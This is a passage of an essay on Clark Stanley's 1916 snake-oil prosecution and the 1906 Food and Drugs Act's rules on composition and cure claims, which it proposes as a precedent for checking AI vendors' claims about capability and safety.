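# The Clark Stanley Snake Oil Case and the 1906 Food and Drugs Act as a Precedent for Policing AI Claims

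## Patent medicines, AI claims and buyers who cannot check

"Snake oil" is a common name for a product that cannot do what its seller promises. The phrase comes from the American trade in patent medicines, branded remedies that makers sold directly to the public, usually of secret composition and seldom patented. The best-known seller was Clark Stanley, who was federally prosecuted under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 over his Snake Oil Liniment, a liquid rubbed into sore joints. Computer scientists now apply the phrase to some artificial intelligence (AI) products. The comparison raises the question of whether the system that caught Stanley has a working counterpart for companies that advertise what their AI can do or promise that it is safe.

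Like Stanley's customers, chatbot users pay for a product, use it, and still do not know whether the seller's claim about it was true.

### Credence goods

Economists sort the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. A buyer can see the colour of a suit before paying (a "search" quality) and learns how well a soap cleans by using it (an "experience" quality). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added "credence" qualities, which the buyer may never be able to judge. Rubin (1997), in *Information Regulation (Incl. Regulation of Advertising)*, gives the example of an unnecessary television repair, after which the set works as it would have without the repair.

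Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) point out in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that the term has since acquired two meanings. Some economists use it for expert services such as car repair, where the customer can see that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. Others use it for any product whose quality is hard to judge even after purchase, such as tuna from a fishery that claims to spare dolphins. The broader sense fits medicines and AI products better, because their buyers usually know what they want but cannot tell whether they got it.

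A man who rubs liniment on a sprained shoulder and finds the pain gone within a week cannot tell whether the liniment helped. Sprains heal on their own, and he has no untreated sprain to show how his shoulder would have felt without the liniment.

Buyers can't easily check a claim that a chatbot is safe, because dangerous answers may be rare. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 10,000, at random. Someone who holds 1,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of seeing none. If the true rate were ten times higher, that chance would still be 37%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 conversations in a row without a failure. The tester must also be able to recognise a dangerous answer, and someone who asks a chatbot about drug doses often can't.

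A soap that doesn't clean loses its customers, but a liniment that does nothing may keep them because their shoulders got better anyway. Rubin concludes that deception is most likely and most harmful with credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use, and that regulation is most useful there "if it is useful at all". The concession carries some weight because Rubin is no enthusiast for regulation. Honest sellers suffer too. If buyers cannot tell good products from bad, good products cost more to make, and nobody can offer a credible guarantee, buyers won't pay extra for quality and sellers have little reason to supply it. An AI developer that spends heavily on safety faces the same problem if customers cannot distinguish its product from a careless rival's.

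Some evidence on what helps comes from studies of markets like car repair. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model two competing repairers and find no equilibrium without fraud. Dulleck and colleagues ran a laboratory market with 936 participants. Competition lowered prices but didn't make the market more efficient, and letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds had little effect. A liability rule, which required sellers to supply a quality good enough to solve the buyer's problem, made the big difference. But the experimenters built that rule into the game so that no seller could break it, whereas real regulators have to catch sellers who break the rules.

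*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) already classifies paid services that use language models (AI systems that produce text) as credence goods, although it examines billing rather than safety.

### The patent medicine trade

The journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams made the fullest contemporary attack on the trade in a series for Collier's Weekly that began in October 1905. In *The Great American Fraud*, Adams (1905) estimated that Americans spent about $75 million a year on patent medicines. Makers openly defended keeping their formulas secret. The retiring president of their trade association, who sold a "consumption cure", told its members that the public did not want the secrets and would be harmed by having them. Another maker, F. J. Cheney, printed a clause in red on his advertising contracts that voided them if a state passed hostile legislation. When one such bill appeared, he reminded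 about forty newspapers of the clause, and by his own account every one of them ran an article the next week.

Buyers got testimonials instead of a formula. Some were fake. Chicago newspapers sent reporters to collect endorsements from local politicians, several of whom later admitted that they had never tasted the product. Adams thought many of the others "genuine enough" but still worthless. Most sick people, he explained, recover whatever they take. Only the survivors can write grateful letters, and the seller prints the warmest ones. Adams also quoted someone with inside knowledge of Peruna, an alcoholic tonic, who said that customers read the testimonials, come to believe in the tonic, feel its gentle stimulant effect "and so they get well".

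Warnings did little to stop people from buying patent medicines. One Chicago drugstore put up a sign calling them worthless and had its salesmen tell customers the same, yet patent medicines still made up a third of its business. Buyers also did not always learn what was known about the products. Chemists at New York City's health department had found dangerous quantities of cocaine in several catarrh powders more than two years earlier, but the department had never published the analyses.

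Adams was a campaigner, and his "gullible America" is probably unfair. An essay in The Conversation on the history of snake oil argues that audiences at travelling medicine shows knew the remedies might not work especially well, and that a bottle was far cheaper than a doctor and not much less effective. This makes the buyers look more sensible, but it makes the credence problem worse, because orthodox medicine gave them no reliable standard for judging the bottle.

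Congress responded with the Food and Drugs Act of June 1906. Swann (1998), a historian at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), stresses that it regulated labels and required no approval before sale. A maker could sell almost anything, but committed the offence of misbranding by shipping it across state lines under a label that was false or misleading in a way the Act forbade. The label also had to state the presence and amount of eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol and cocaine. The Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, the forerunner of the FDA, administered the law, which was enforced by seizing goods and prosecuting sellers. The Act did not cover newspaper advertising, where the trade made its boldest promises.

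### Composition, effect and safety

How a label law applies depends on the kind of statement the label makes, and the same is true of an AI advertisement. An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers tuned on large amounts of data, instead of from rules a programmer wrote. A chatbot is a product built on an AI model. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. When large developers release a model, they commonly publish a safety report describing the evaluations they ran, the results and the safeguards they added.

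A composition claim states what a product is or contains. "Snake oil" is a composition claim, and a chemist can check whether a product contains it without knowing anything about pain. "Run by AI" is another. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes ScaleFactor, a start-up that claimed to have AI able to replace small firms' accountants. Former employees said that dozens of human accountants had done most of the work by hand. ScaleFactor's claim was as plainly false as a label listing an ingredient the product lacks. Milder cases are harder to judge because "AI" has no agreed definition, and a vendor can apply the word to a short list of hand-written rules without quite lying.

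An effect claim is about what a product does. Stanley promised "immediate relief" in his advertisements, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How Snake Oil Became a Symbol of Fraud and Deception*. Microsoft announced in 2018 that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as people do. Raji and colleagues report that outside researchers soon found the software did not match human translators when they compared whole documents or used expert translators. A better test can therefore show that an effect claim is false even if the claim was true on the original test. Results can also depend on a product's settings. When the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's face-recognition service at its default setting, the service matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a stricter threshold, but it had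 used the looser ones in its own promotion of the service.

A safety claim is an effect claim that something will not happen, or will happen only at a stated low rate. A promise that a soothing syrup is harmless to infants would be a safety claim; Adams wrote that the opium in such syrups stunted or killed infants. An AI developer might claim that its chatbot refuses to help anyone make a biological weapon, or that it complies with fewer than one such request in a thousand. A single counterexample refutes the claim that it always refuses, but confirming a low rate takes a great many trials that resemble what a determined misuser would try.

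### Who called it snake oil, and why

In *How to recognize AI snake oil*, a talk at MIT, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divided AI into three groups and directed his criticism at systems that predict social outcomes, such as who will reoffend or who will do well in a job. He called one product, which claimed to assess a candidate's personality from a 30-second video, "an elaborate random number generator". He said that systems for perception, such as those that recognise faces or transcribe speech, had made real and rapid progress, and that systems that automate judgement, such as spam filters, were imperfect but improving.

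As evidence, he cited a contest in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict how children's lives would turn out, using about 13,000 pieces of data on each family. The best entries barely beat a simple formula that used four pieces of data. He also cited COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether a defendant will offend again, which used 137 features and was right about 65% of the time. A formula that used only age and number of prior offences was right 67% of the time.

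The slides drew tens of thousands of downloads, according to the business magazine Raconteur, and Narayanan expanded them into a book with Sayash Kapoor, then a graduate student. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point* quotes their definition of AI snake oil as "AI that does not and cannot work as advertised". They never meant the term to cover all AI. A preview on their website, *A sneak peek into the book*, credits the image generator DALL-E 2 with massive progress but dismisses COMPAS.

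This is mostly a complaint about effect claims, since a hiring tool may contain real machine learning and still fail at its task. Composition matters in Narayanan's guess about why such tools sell. He suggests that some AI has achieved remarkable things, the public cannot tell one kind from another, and companies use the word "AI" to benefit from its reputation. Snake oil may have had a similar history. Stanley used the name to sell his product, and Nate Pedersen, co-author of a book on quackery, told Smithsonian magazine that the oil of Chinese water snakes, which immigrant railway workers brought to America, did reduce inflammation.

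Raji and colleagues make an argument about policy and mention the snake-oil metaphor only in passing. In 2022, they complained that lawmakers and ethicists debated whether AI was fair or explainable while taking for granted that it worked. They picked out 283 cases, dating from 2012 to 2021, from a database of more than 800 AI controversies. In each case, people reported harm from a failure of the technology itself. They argued that the first question should be whether a system works at all, since a product that fails has no benefits to weigh against its harms. They also dismissed worry about highly capable AI as extremely premature. That judgement has not held up, but the argument about false claims doesn't depend on it.

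Their cases also show where the analogy with medicine is weak. People who bought the liniment used it themselves. But when Michigan's automated system falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment-benefit fraud, the buyer was the state. An honest label would have helped those people only if the state had read it and taken it seriously.

### A mouse with imaginary AI

Adams's point about testimonials now has a small laboratory counterpart. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 participants an ordinary office mouse and had them click on targets of varying size and distance. Each participant did the task under three descriptions of the mouse, in varying order: a plain mouse, a mouse with "predictive AI" that smoothed the cursor's path, and a mouse that AI adjusted through a sensor under the left hand.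 The AI did not exist and the sensor measured nothing. The experimenters staged a minor connection error to make the set-up convincing.

Before each round, participants rated how well they expected to do compared with the other versions, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better).

| | Plain mouse | "Predictive AI" | "AI with biosensor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1–7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
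| Clicks that missed | 9.00% | 8.21% | 8.97% |
| Usability rating afterwards (0–100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

Participants' expectations rose sharply, but their performance did not change. The biosensor version scored lower on usability, but the difference was not statistically significant under the test that suited the data. In the interviews, though, most participants reported noticing some AI support, and several called the "predictive" mouse smoother or faster. None suspected a deception, even when the interviewer asked about one, so any of them could have written a sincere testimonial.

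The study doesn't support much more than that. Nearly all of its 28 participants were students in technical fields, and a sample that small could reliably detect only medium or larger effects, so the study may have missed a slight change in performance. The rise in expectations is also less surprising than it looks, because the experimenters told participants that the mouse would help them just before asking whether they would do better. Participants paid nothing, and von Felten and colleagues did not test for harm. People may also judge a familiar object like a mouse more soberly than they would a medical chatbot.

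A measurement that did not depend on anyone's impressions exposed the imaginary AI. The 1906 Act assigned such measurements to government chemists, and its enforcement had five parts, each of which can be compared with the policing of AI claims. The first was a claim definite enough to be false. The second was a sample, which inspectors had to take from the product the public was getting. The third was a chemical test that bore on the claim. The fourth was the proof the law required from the government, including whether it had to show that the seller meant to deceive. The fifth was the outcome, a fine or some other order, which might or might not change what sellers did next.

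## The case against Clark Stanley, from sample to fine

Nearly everything in print about Clark Stanley's early life comes from Stanley himself. In 1897 he published *The Life and Adventures of the American Cow-Boy*, a pamphlet that was part guide for would-be cowboys and part advertisement for his liniment. He wrote that he was born in Abilene, Texas, in 1854. Hastings, a curator at the Clements Library in Michigan, points out in *The Original Snake Oil Salesman* that Abilene dates only from 1881. Stanley also wrote that he had spent two years with the Hopi, a Native American people of the Southwest, learned the secret of their snake oil from a medicine man, and then improved it. Hastings thinks Stanley may have watched a Hopi Snake Dance, as white tourists sometimes could, but knows of no direct evidence that the Hopi used snake oil as a medicine.

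Stanley claimed, in his most famous story, that he killed hundreds of snakes before an audience at the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago and made liniment from them. Llewellyn (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of the Rattlesnake King*, an article for bottle collectors, repeats this as fact. But Stanley's name is missing from the official lists of exhibitors, so Hastings concludes that any show must have been unofficial. Olausson (2015), in *Ormolja*, a Swedish history of snake oil, is more sceptical, because such a spectacle would have left eyewitness reports and there are none.

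Olausson even wonders whether Stanley ever got further west than Providence, Rhode Island, where he had a real company. But Stanley evidently did perform with live snakes, whatever happened in Chicago. A newspaper account that Llewellyn retells describes him in Hartford, Connecticut, west of Providence, on 1 July 1902, beheading and skinning a rattlesnake outside the city hall while dressed in a cowboy-and-Indian costume with a snakeskin tie.

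The Food and Drugs Act applied to what a salesman put on the package, not to exaggerated claims he made from a stage.

### What Stanley put on the bottle

The liniment cost 50 cents. The Shaker Museum's *Bottle, Apothecary* describes a surviving bottle from a Shaker religious community at Hancock, Massachusetts. The bottle is clear glass with a cork and holds a yellow liquid. Stanley's label recommended the product "for the Cure of all Pain and Lameness". Elsewhere he named specific conditions, which Hastings lists as rheumatism, gout, headache, toothache, sore throat, indigestion, frostbite, partial paralysis, lumbago, neuralgia, and the bites of insects and reptiles.

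In 1905 Stanley registered a trade mark consisting of the product's name and his portrait with four coiled snakes around it. The registration protected only his brand, but Olausson writes that Stanley quoted its number in his advertising as if it were evidence of the liniment's composition or effect. Stanley also warned druggists in a printed circular to beware of fraudulent imitations.

The bottle carried a composition claim (snake oil, in words and pictures) and an effect claim (the cure of all pain). Buyers had some reason to care about the composition claim, because snake oil was an old remedy in America. Olausson traces it to Virginia in 1687, and Hastings quotes a French captain who reported in the 1750s that the Choctaw rubbed rattlesnake fat on rheumatic joints. These dates undercut the popular story that Chinese railway workers introduced snake oil in the nineteenth century. Hastings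 finds little beyond circumstantial evidence for that story.

Sources disagree about whether real snake oil did any good. Hastings accepts that omega-3 fatty acids, which are more plentiful in Chinese water snakes than in rattlesnakes, can help reduce inflammation when rubbed on the skin. Olausson says that people have to swallow the relevant fatty acid to benefit from it, and that people who used snake oil on sore joints always rubbed it on. When customers asked for oil of snake, skunk, dog or earthworm, some druggists of the time sold them a plausible mixture of ordinary fats and felt no guilt, because they thought the genuine oils were just as worthless.

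The law took a stricter view of such substitutions.

### From the druggist's shelf to the US attorney

Stanley ran his factory in Providence, and making a misbranded liniment there broke no federal law. Section 1 of the U.S. Congress' *Pure food act* (1906) banned the manufacture of misbranded drugs only in the territories and the District of Columbia. Section 2 banned shipping them from one state to another, and Stanley's liniment had gone from Rhode Island to Massachusetts. If he had sold every bottle inside Rhode Island, section 2 would not have applied to him.

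The government needed a sample of what Stanley had shipped. Section 3 required three cabinet secretaries to write rules for collecting specimens, including goods on sale in unbroken packages outside the state that produced them. The section did not require the maker's consent, so an official could take the same bottle a customer would have bought.

Under section 4, the specimen went to the Bureau of Chemistry or to a laboratory under its supervision. The Bureau's chemists had to identify the contents and compare them with the label to determine whether the product was adulterated or misbranded. If the product appeared to break the law, the Secretary of Agriculture had to notify the supplier of the sample and offer a hearing. If there still appeared to be a violation, he had to certify the facts "at once" to the US attorney for the district and enclose the analysis, which the responsible analyst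 or officer had authenticated under oath.

The Bureau could not fine anybody; only a court could. Section 5 required the US attorney to start proceedings "without delay", and also let state health, food and drug officers bring evidence to the US attorney themselves.

Officials often found goods in shops, so they might easily have prosecuted a druggist who knew no more about the liniment than his customers did. Section 9 of the Act protected a dealer who could produce a signed guaranty from his supplier that the product complied with the Act, and it made the supplier liable instead. Makers who wanted druggists to stock their remedies therefore had good reason to sign.

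Section 4 also required the government to publish a notice after the court's judgment. People can still reconstruct small cases like Stanley's because of these Notices of Judgment. According to the National Library of Medicine's *NLM History of Medicine Division Releases Digital Archive of FDA Court Cases*, the evidence files behind the notices fill more than 2,000 feet of shelving and include laboratory results, correspondence, labels and product samples.

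### When a label broke the law

Under Section 8, a drug was misbranded if its package or label carried "any statement, design, or device" about the product or its ingredients that was "false or misleading in any particular". The definition therefore covered pictures as well as words, and Stanley's trade mark showed four snakes. A drug was also misbranded if it imitated another article or was offered for sale under another article's name, which fairly describes mineral oil in a bottle marked "snake oil".

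Olausson describes the Act as requiring, in principle, a correct list of contents, but its text required drug makers to declare only the eleven dangerous ingredients on its list. Stanley got into trouble because he named an ingredient. None of the ingredients that chemists reported in his liniment was on the Act's list, so he could have sold the same liquid as "Clark Stanley's Liniment" without disclosing that it was mostly petroleum, and committed no offence as far as its composition went.

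Prosecuting a seller and seizing his goods were separate proceedings with different results:

| | Prosecution of a person (section 2) | Seizure of goods (section 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | Whoever shipped the product | The product itself |
| What the government had to locate | Proof of a shipment between states | Goods in transit, unsold or still in unbroken packages |
| Result if the government won | A fine of up to $200 for a first offence; up to $300, a year in prison, or both for later ones | Destruction or sale of the goods |
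| Way out for the owner | None after conviction, apart from appeal | Pay the costs and post a bond not to sell the goods illegally, if the court agreed |

The difference appears in the case names. The party named as opposing the United States was Clark Stanley in his case, but "Seven Cases" of the medicine in a case over a patent medicine called Eckman's Alterative. The Eckman's case reached the Supreme Court, and *Public Health Reports* covered it in *The Sherley Amendment to the Pure Food and Drugs Act Is Constitutional* (1916).

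Officials could seize a product without convicting its maker, but this took only the bottles they could find off the market. Prosecution put the maker's name on a public record but did not remove any bottles from sale.

### What the chemists found

The Bureau's chemists reported that Stanley's liniment was a light mineral oil, a petroleum product, mixed with about 1% fatty oil, probably beef fat. It also contained capsicum (red pepper) and possibly a trace of camphor and turpentine.

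Retellings tend to drop the "possibly". Llewellyn lists camphor and turpentine without it and writes that officials found no snake products whatsoever. The analysis that Hastings quotes is slightly more careful. Snake oil is rendered snake fat, so any snake in the bottle had to be in the 1% that the chemists thought probably came from cattle. Even if that fat did come from snakes, a customer who paid for snake oil was getting mostly petroleum.

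The analysis could not show what Stanley had sold in earlier years. Llewellyn suggests that he began with real rattlesnake oil and changed the formula when demand outran the supply of snakes, but offers no evidence. One piece of evidence in Stanley's favour is a 1909 news item reporting that his company ordered 50 kilograms of dried rattlesnake from a farm in Texas. Olausson remarks that, if the item is true, the order must have lasted for years. The snakes may have gone into an earlier version of the liniment, or Stanley may have wanted them for display.

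### Which year, which goods, which lie

Stanley pleaded nolo contendere in the federal district court for Rhode Island, meaning he accepted punishment without contesting or admitting the charge. The court fined him $20, the price of 40 bottles, and Olausson adds that Stanley had to pay court costs. Accounts differ on the rest of the case.

| | Year given | How officials got the liniment | What Stanley had done wrong |
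|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings | Charge in 1916 | Not stated | Falsely presented it as a remedy for many ailments |
| Olausson | Laboratory test in 1916 | A sample | Promised cures it did not provide; it also held no snake oil |
| Llewellyn | Seizure in 1917 | Seized a shipment | Misbranding, after tests found no snake products |

The year 1917 is probably a confusion with the published notice of Stanley's case, number 4944, which Olausson cites from a government supplement of that year. Notices could appear long after the events. The National Library of Medicine's *Misbranding of "Mother Noble's Healing Syrup"* (1917), number 4579 in the same series, came out in March 1917 and concerned goods seized in June 1914. A similar delay would put Stanley's shipment well before 1916, and Olausson's date for the laboratory test may also be too late. None of the three accounts dates the shipment or the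 plea, so 1916 is best taken only as the year of the case.

The seizure Llewellyn reports is doubtful. Courts impose fines on people, so the case that ended with Stanley paying $20 must have been a prosecution, which required only a sample. The government could also have seized a shipment, but neither Hastings nor Olausson mentions a seizure. Olausson's omission is more significant because he describes the seizure of 51 bottles from another snake-oil seller in the same year. Even a "seizure date" in the archive would not fully settle whether Stanley's goods were seized. The Mother Noble's entry has one, although that case was a prosecution in which the company pleaded guilty and paid $40. In entries for prosecutions, the date may record only when officials obtained the goods.

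The reason for Stanley's fine matters more, because it determines what the case is a precedent for. Hastings ties the fine to the false promise of a remedy, not to the absence of snake oil, as the popular version does. Olausson supports this by quoting the notice. He lists what Stanley had promised in a booklet that came with the liniment (help for rheumatism, sciatica, sprains, bunions, sore throat, paralysis and much else), then quotes the government's reply, "when, in truth and in fact, it was not". He also reports the missing snake oil, but as a finding of the analysis rather than the reason for the fine.

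The charge was therefore most likely about the cure, though it may have covered the name as well, since the government could put both complaints in one case. It seems to have done so against the owner of those 51 bottles, Aaron McCarty, a white showman who performed as an Indian chief called White Eagle. His "Indian Rattlesnake Oil Liniment" was kerosene with some vegetable or animal oil and a little sassafras for the smell. Olausson writes that it was misbranded because it contained no rattlesnake oil, and that the government also denied that it cured diphtheria, worms, asthma, deafness and other ailments. McCarty pleaded guilty, and the court fined him $50 and costs.

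The law on cure claims was newer than the law on ingredients. Congress added a clause in 1912 covering statements about curative effect that were "false and fraudulent", in the words of a later court opinion on vLex, a legal database. The Supreme Court upheld the clause on 10 January 1916, in the Eckman's case, so anyone charged under it later that year could no longer hope that the courts would strike it down.

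### What a list of ingredients could prove

If the charge was about cures, the chemists had not tested it directly, because they had identified what was in the liniment without trying it on patients.

The government evidently considered this enough evidence for a charge, and not only against Stanley. A notice in the National Library of Medicine's collection concerns Gingerole, an ointment of petrolatum with capsicum, ginger, turpentine, menthol and possibly camphor. Gingerole contained ginger, so its name was accurate, but the government used the same kind of analysis to support a charge that the maker had falsely and fraudulently promised to cure pneumonia, rheumatism, pleurisy, croup and asthma.

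The argument in such a case has two steps. A chemist shows what the product is made of, and then someone with medical knowledge says that those substances cannot do what the seller promised. The second step is easy when the seller promises to cure pneumonia with petroleum jelly and ginger. It is also easy for many of the ailments Stanley listed, since nobody needs a clinical trial to doubt that mineral oil and red pepper cure paralysis.

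It is harder to judge whether the liniment relieved pain. Capsaicin, the substance that makes red pepper hot, is still used in pain creams. Futility Closet's *Snake Oil* (2005), a short blog post, notes that Stanley's formula is close to that of modern capsaicin liniments and may have worked much as he intended. Olausson says that the mixture could well sell today as a massage oil. A blog post and a passing remark are weak evidence, and the version of the analysis in circulation doesn't give the amount of capsicum. Mineral oil with only a pinch of pepper might not contain enough capsaicin to affect the nerves in the skin. Still, it is quite possible that Stanley's liniment gave some people some relief.

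To find out whether the liniment helped rheumatism, someone would have had to compare people who used it with people who rubbed on plain mineral oil. The chemists could not have answered that question by measuring the capsicum more exactly, or even by finding pure rattlesnake fat in the bottle, which would only have shown that the name on the label was true.

Stanley made the government's job easier by promising too much. He claimed his liniment would cure all pain and lameness, so a single kind of pain it did not relieve was enough to make the claim false. The government would have found it much harder to convict a seller from a list of ingredients if he had promised only that the same liniment would soothe some aches for an hour.

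No court had to examine the second step in Stanley's case, because he pleaded nolo contendere, meaning he didn't fight the charge. The National Library of Medicine's *Misbranding of "Tweed's Liniment"* records the same plea from a company manager, William L. Davis, who paid $10.

### The name comes off the label

Llewellyn writes that Stanley soon went out of business and never recovered, but gives no date or evidence. Hastings goes further and treats the fine as the end of medicinal snake oil. That is hard to accept given what other sellers did next.

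In the year after McCarty's case, officials seized another shipment from Ohio. The product's name no longer mentioned rattlesnakes and was now "Indian Oil Liniment". In Tennessee, the Herb Juice Medicine Company began selling Miller's Antiseptic Oil in the spring of 1916 with the subtitle "known as snake oil", and printed "Snake Oil" in by far the largest letters in its advertisements. The company adjusted the wording only towards the 1920s, under pressure from the Act. It still kept "snake oil" on the package as the product's former name, although the bottle contained none.

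A seller can easily correct a claim about a product's composition by changing a word, without changing the liquid. Judging by the number of advertisements, which he admits is a crude measure, Olausson finds that snake oil did not seriously decline in the United States until the 1930s.

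## False about what a product is, or about what it does

Stanley's bottle bore two false claims, one about containing snake oil and one about treating pain. For most of the time the 1906 Act was in force, American law treated false claims about cures much more leniently than false claims about ingredients. The reason goes back to an earlier case about healing by mail.

### Cures as matters of opinion

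The American School of Magnetic Healing, in Nevada, Missouri, taught that the mind largely caused human illness and could largely remedy it. Much of its treatment was advice sent by letter. By its own account, it received about 3,000 letters and $1,000 to $1,600 in payments a day. In May 1900, after complaints that the school blamed on competitors, the Postmaster General declared it a scheme for getting money by false pretences. He ordered the local postmaster, J. M. McAnnulty, to return mail addressed to the school to its senders, marked "fraudulent".

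The school sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court sided with it in *American School of Magnetic Healing v. McAnnulty* (1902). The Court held that the postal laws covered actual fraud but gave the Postmaster General no power over opinions he thought false. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case quotes Justice Rufus Peckham's remark that there "is no exact standard of absolute truth" on the mind's effect on the body.

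The ruling was narrower than it sounds. The government had argued that the school had no case even if its story was true, so the judges had to assume that it was true and that the school was a legitimate business. They left the postmaster free to prove at a trial that the school, as actually run, was a fraud. Even so, the ruling gave sellers of cures an argument that defendants still use. Harkonen, who was convicted in a case about drug marketing, relied unsuccessfully on the U.S. Supreme Court's 1902 decision when he told an appeals court that there was genuine debate over whether a treatment had caused an effect.

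### A cancer remedy that broke no law

James Harkless, who had argued the school's case before the U.S. Supreme Court, returned there in 1911 to defend a Dr. Johnson of Kansas City. Johnson sold a "Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer", a set of remedies that included "Cancerine tablets" and a "Blood Purifier". On the labels he promised "splendid results" with cancer for patients who took the Blood Purifier with the other remedies. He claimed that another remedy, applied to a lump, would make it soften, shrink and disappear into the body. He also printed "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act", a maker's assurance to dealers that a frightened patient could easily mistake for government approval.

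Prosecutors charged Johnson with shipping misbranded drugs from Missouri to Washington, D.C., alleging that the remedies were "wholly worthless" and that he knew it. The trial judge threw out the charges, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that ruling by six votes to three in *United States v. Johnson* (1911). The justices assumed that the labels were false or misleading but disagreed about whether that kind of falsehood was an offence.

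Section 8 of the Act forbade false or misleading statements about a drug "or the ingredients or substances contained therein". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, reasoned that in ordinary English a false statement about ingredients meant a false statement of what they were, and he read the words about the drug itself the same way. The specific offences listed next in the section, such as selling a drug under another drug's name or leaving alcohol off the label, also concerned identity.

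Holmes also had two practical reasons. First, a shipper could be guilty of misbranding without knowing that the label was false. Holmes thought it natural to put that risk on people who ought to know what they are shipping, but unlikely that Congress had made them answer for "mistaken praise". Second, Congress had given questions of misbranding to the Bureau of Chemistry, which would be an odd choice if they concerned medicine rather than ingredients.

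He left open the possibility that the label could have counted as a false statement about what the bottles held if prosecutors had alleged that they held water. But the prosecutors had called the contents worthless without describing them.

Justice Charles Evans Hughes, joined by two colleagues, replied with the history of the clause. The Senate had passed a version limited to "constituent ingredients". The House struck out "constituent", and the final bill added the words about the drug itself. Hughes argued that Congress would hardly have widened the text this way if it wanted to cover only identity. Most patent medicines had trade names and disclosed little about their contents, so on Holmes's reading their makers could say almost anything else. Hughes also cited nearly thirty cases in which sellers had pleaded guilty over promised cures or had not contested the seizure of their goods,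 including a guilty plea over a cancer cure called Cancerine.

Holmes did not answer the point about the drafting, and Hughes was probably closer to what Congress meant. But even Hughes would have acquitted any seller whose claim was a matter of opinion and convicted only where the remedy was "absolutely worthless", so a drug of slight or disputed value would have been safe under either view. One newspaper headlined its report of the decision *Patent Medicines May Promise Cures*.

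### "False and fraudulent"

In August 1912 Congress passed the Sherley Amendment, named after the congressman who proposed it, which added the clause on "false and fraudulent" claims of curative effect. The amendment also covered leaflets inside the package. Congress kept the older wording, "false or misleading", for everything else, so what the government had to prove now depended on the kind of claim.

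| Period | Composition claim on a drug label | Effect claim on a drug label |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 to May 1911, as officials applied the Act | Prove it false or misleading | Prove it false or misleading |
| After *Johnson*, May 1911 | Prove it false or misleading | No offence, unless the claim also implied something false about the contents |
| After the Sherley Amendment, August 1912 | Prove it false or misleading | Prove it false, and prove fraud |

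The first big test of the amendment concerned Eckman's Alterative, a tonic that cost $2 a bottle and was 12% alcohol by weight. Its maker wrote of tuberculosis in a leaflet, "We know it has cured". Four months after the amendment passed, the government went to court to condemn cases of the tonic in Omaha. The company relied on *McAnnulty* to argue that cures were a field of speculation and that a law about them was too uncertain to support a definite charge.

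The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alternative v. United States* (1916), and this time Hughes wrote for the whole Court. He explained that the amendment was definite enough because Congress had deliberately left out honest differences of opinion. But this meant the government had to establish "actual intent to deceive".

Hughes seems to have thought the government could meet this burden by inferring intent from the circumstances. Makers were better placed than other people to know about their remedies, so the law could hold them to good faith. "State of mind is itself a fact", he wrote, so a man who professes faith in a remedy he knows to be useless is lying about his own mind. Some promises were so plainly false that only a cheat would make them. The Court never had to apply this reasoning to evidence about the tonic, because the company rested its whole defence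 on the legal objections.

### What it cost to prove intent

The government did not have to prove what sellers like Stanley believed when they did not contest the charge. Sellers who went to trial could do surprisingly well.

In 1914 the Natura Company of San Francisco shipped a grey powder called Akoz to Utah. The Bureau of Chemistry found that it was essentially clay. Customers added a small packet to half a gallon of water, and the resulting clear liquid held 200 parts per million of solids, mostly calcium sulphate. That is less than half a gram per half gallon, and tap water in many homes contains as much. The company recommended Akoz for indigestion, kidney trouble, rheumatism, diabetes and toothache, among other things. In *United States v. Natura Co* (1917), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California tried the case without a jury and found the company not guilty.

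The intent rule alone may not fully explain the acquittal. The government also had to prove the statements false, and the company had called Akoz a "remedy", a looser word than "cure". A federal appeals court later cited the decision as an example of judicial line-drawing it disapproved of. Still, the case shows that a damning analysis did not guarantee a conviction.

A clearer example is Banbar, which its maker sold for diabetes as an alternative to insulin, the only drug that worked. According to the FDA's *80 Years of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018), the agency gave the court evidence that Banbar had no effect and disproved the maker's evidence that it did. The government still lost because it had not shown that the maker intended to defraud anyone. People with diabetes who gave up insulin for Banbar were in the same danger even if its maker believed it worked.

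Requiring proof of intent also gives sellers a reason not to test their products. A maker who ran a careful trial, saw the remedy fail and kept selling it had created strong evidence against himself, while one who never ran a trial and relied on grateful letters from customers could go on believing that it worked. An AI company would have the same reason to avoid testing its product for a fault it suspected.

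The FDA writes that the need to prove intent left it "rarely able" to act against fraudulent products. That seems slightly overstated, since one of its own examples is Pabst's Okay Specific, a gonorrhoea remedy that it acted against for misbranding 23 times between 1917 and 1934. Still, the first 22 actions did not end the remedy's sale. The FDA's examples also lean towards failures, because they come from an exhibition that its staff assembled in 1933 to show the public the law's limits. Other makers moved their promises from the label to their advertisements, which the Act did not cover. Congress dropped the need to prove intent in 1938.

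### Lard, camphor and the word "invaluable"

Besides intent, the government had to prove that a promised effect was false, and it usually reasoned from a list of ingredients. Nobody challenged that reasoning in Stanley's case, but the makers of Lee's Save the Baby did in theirs.

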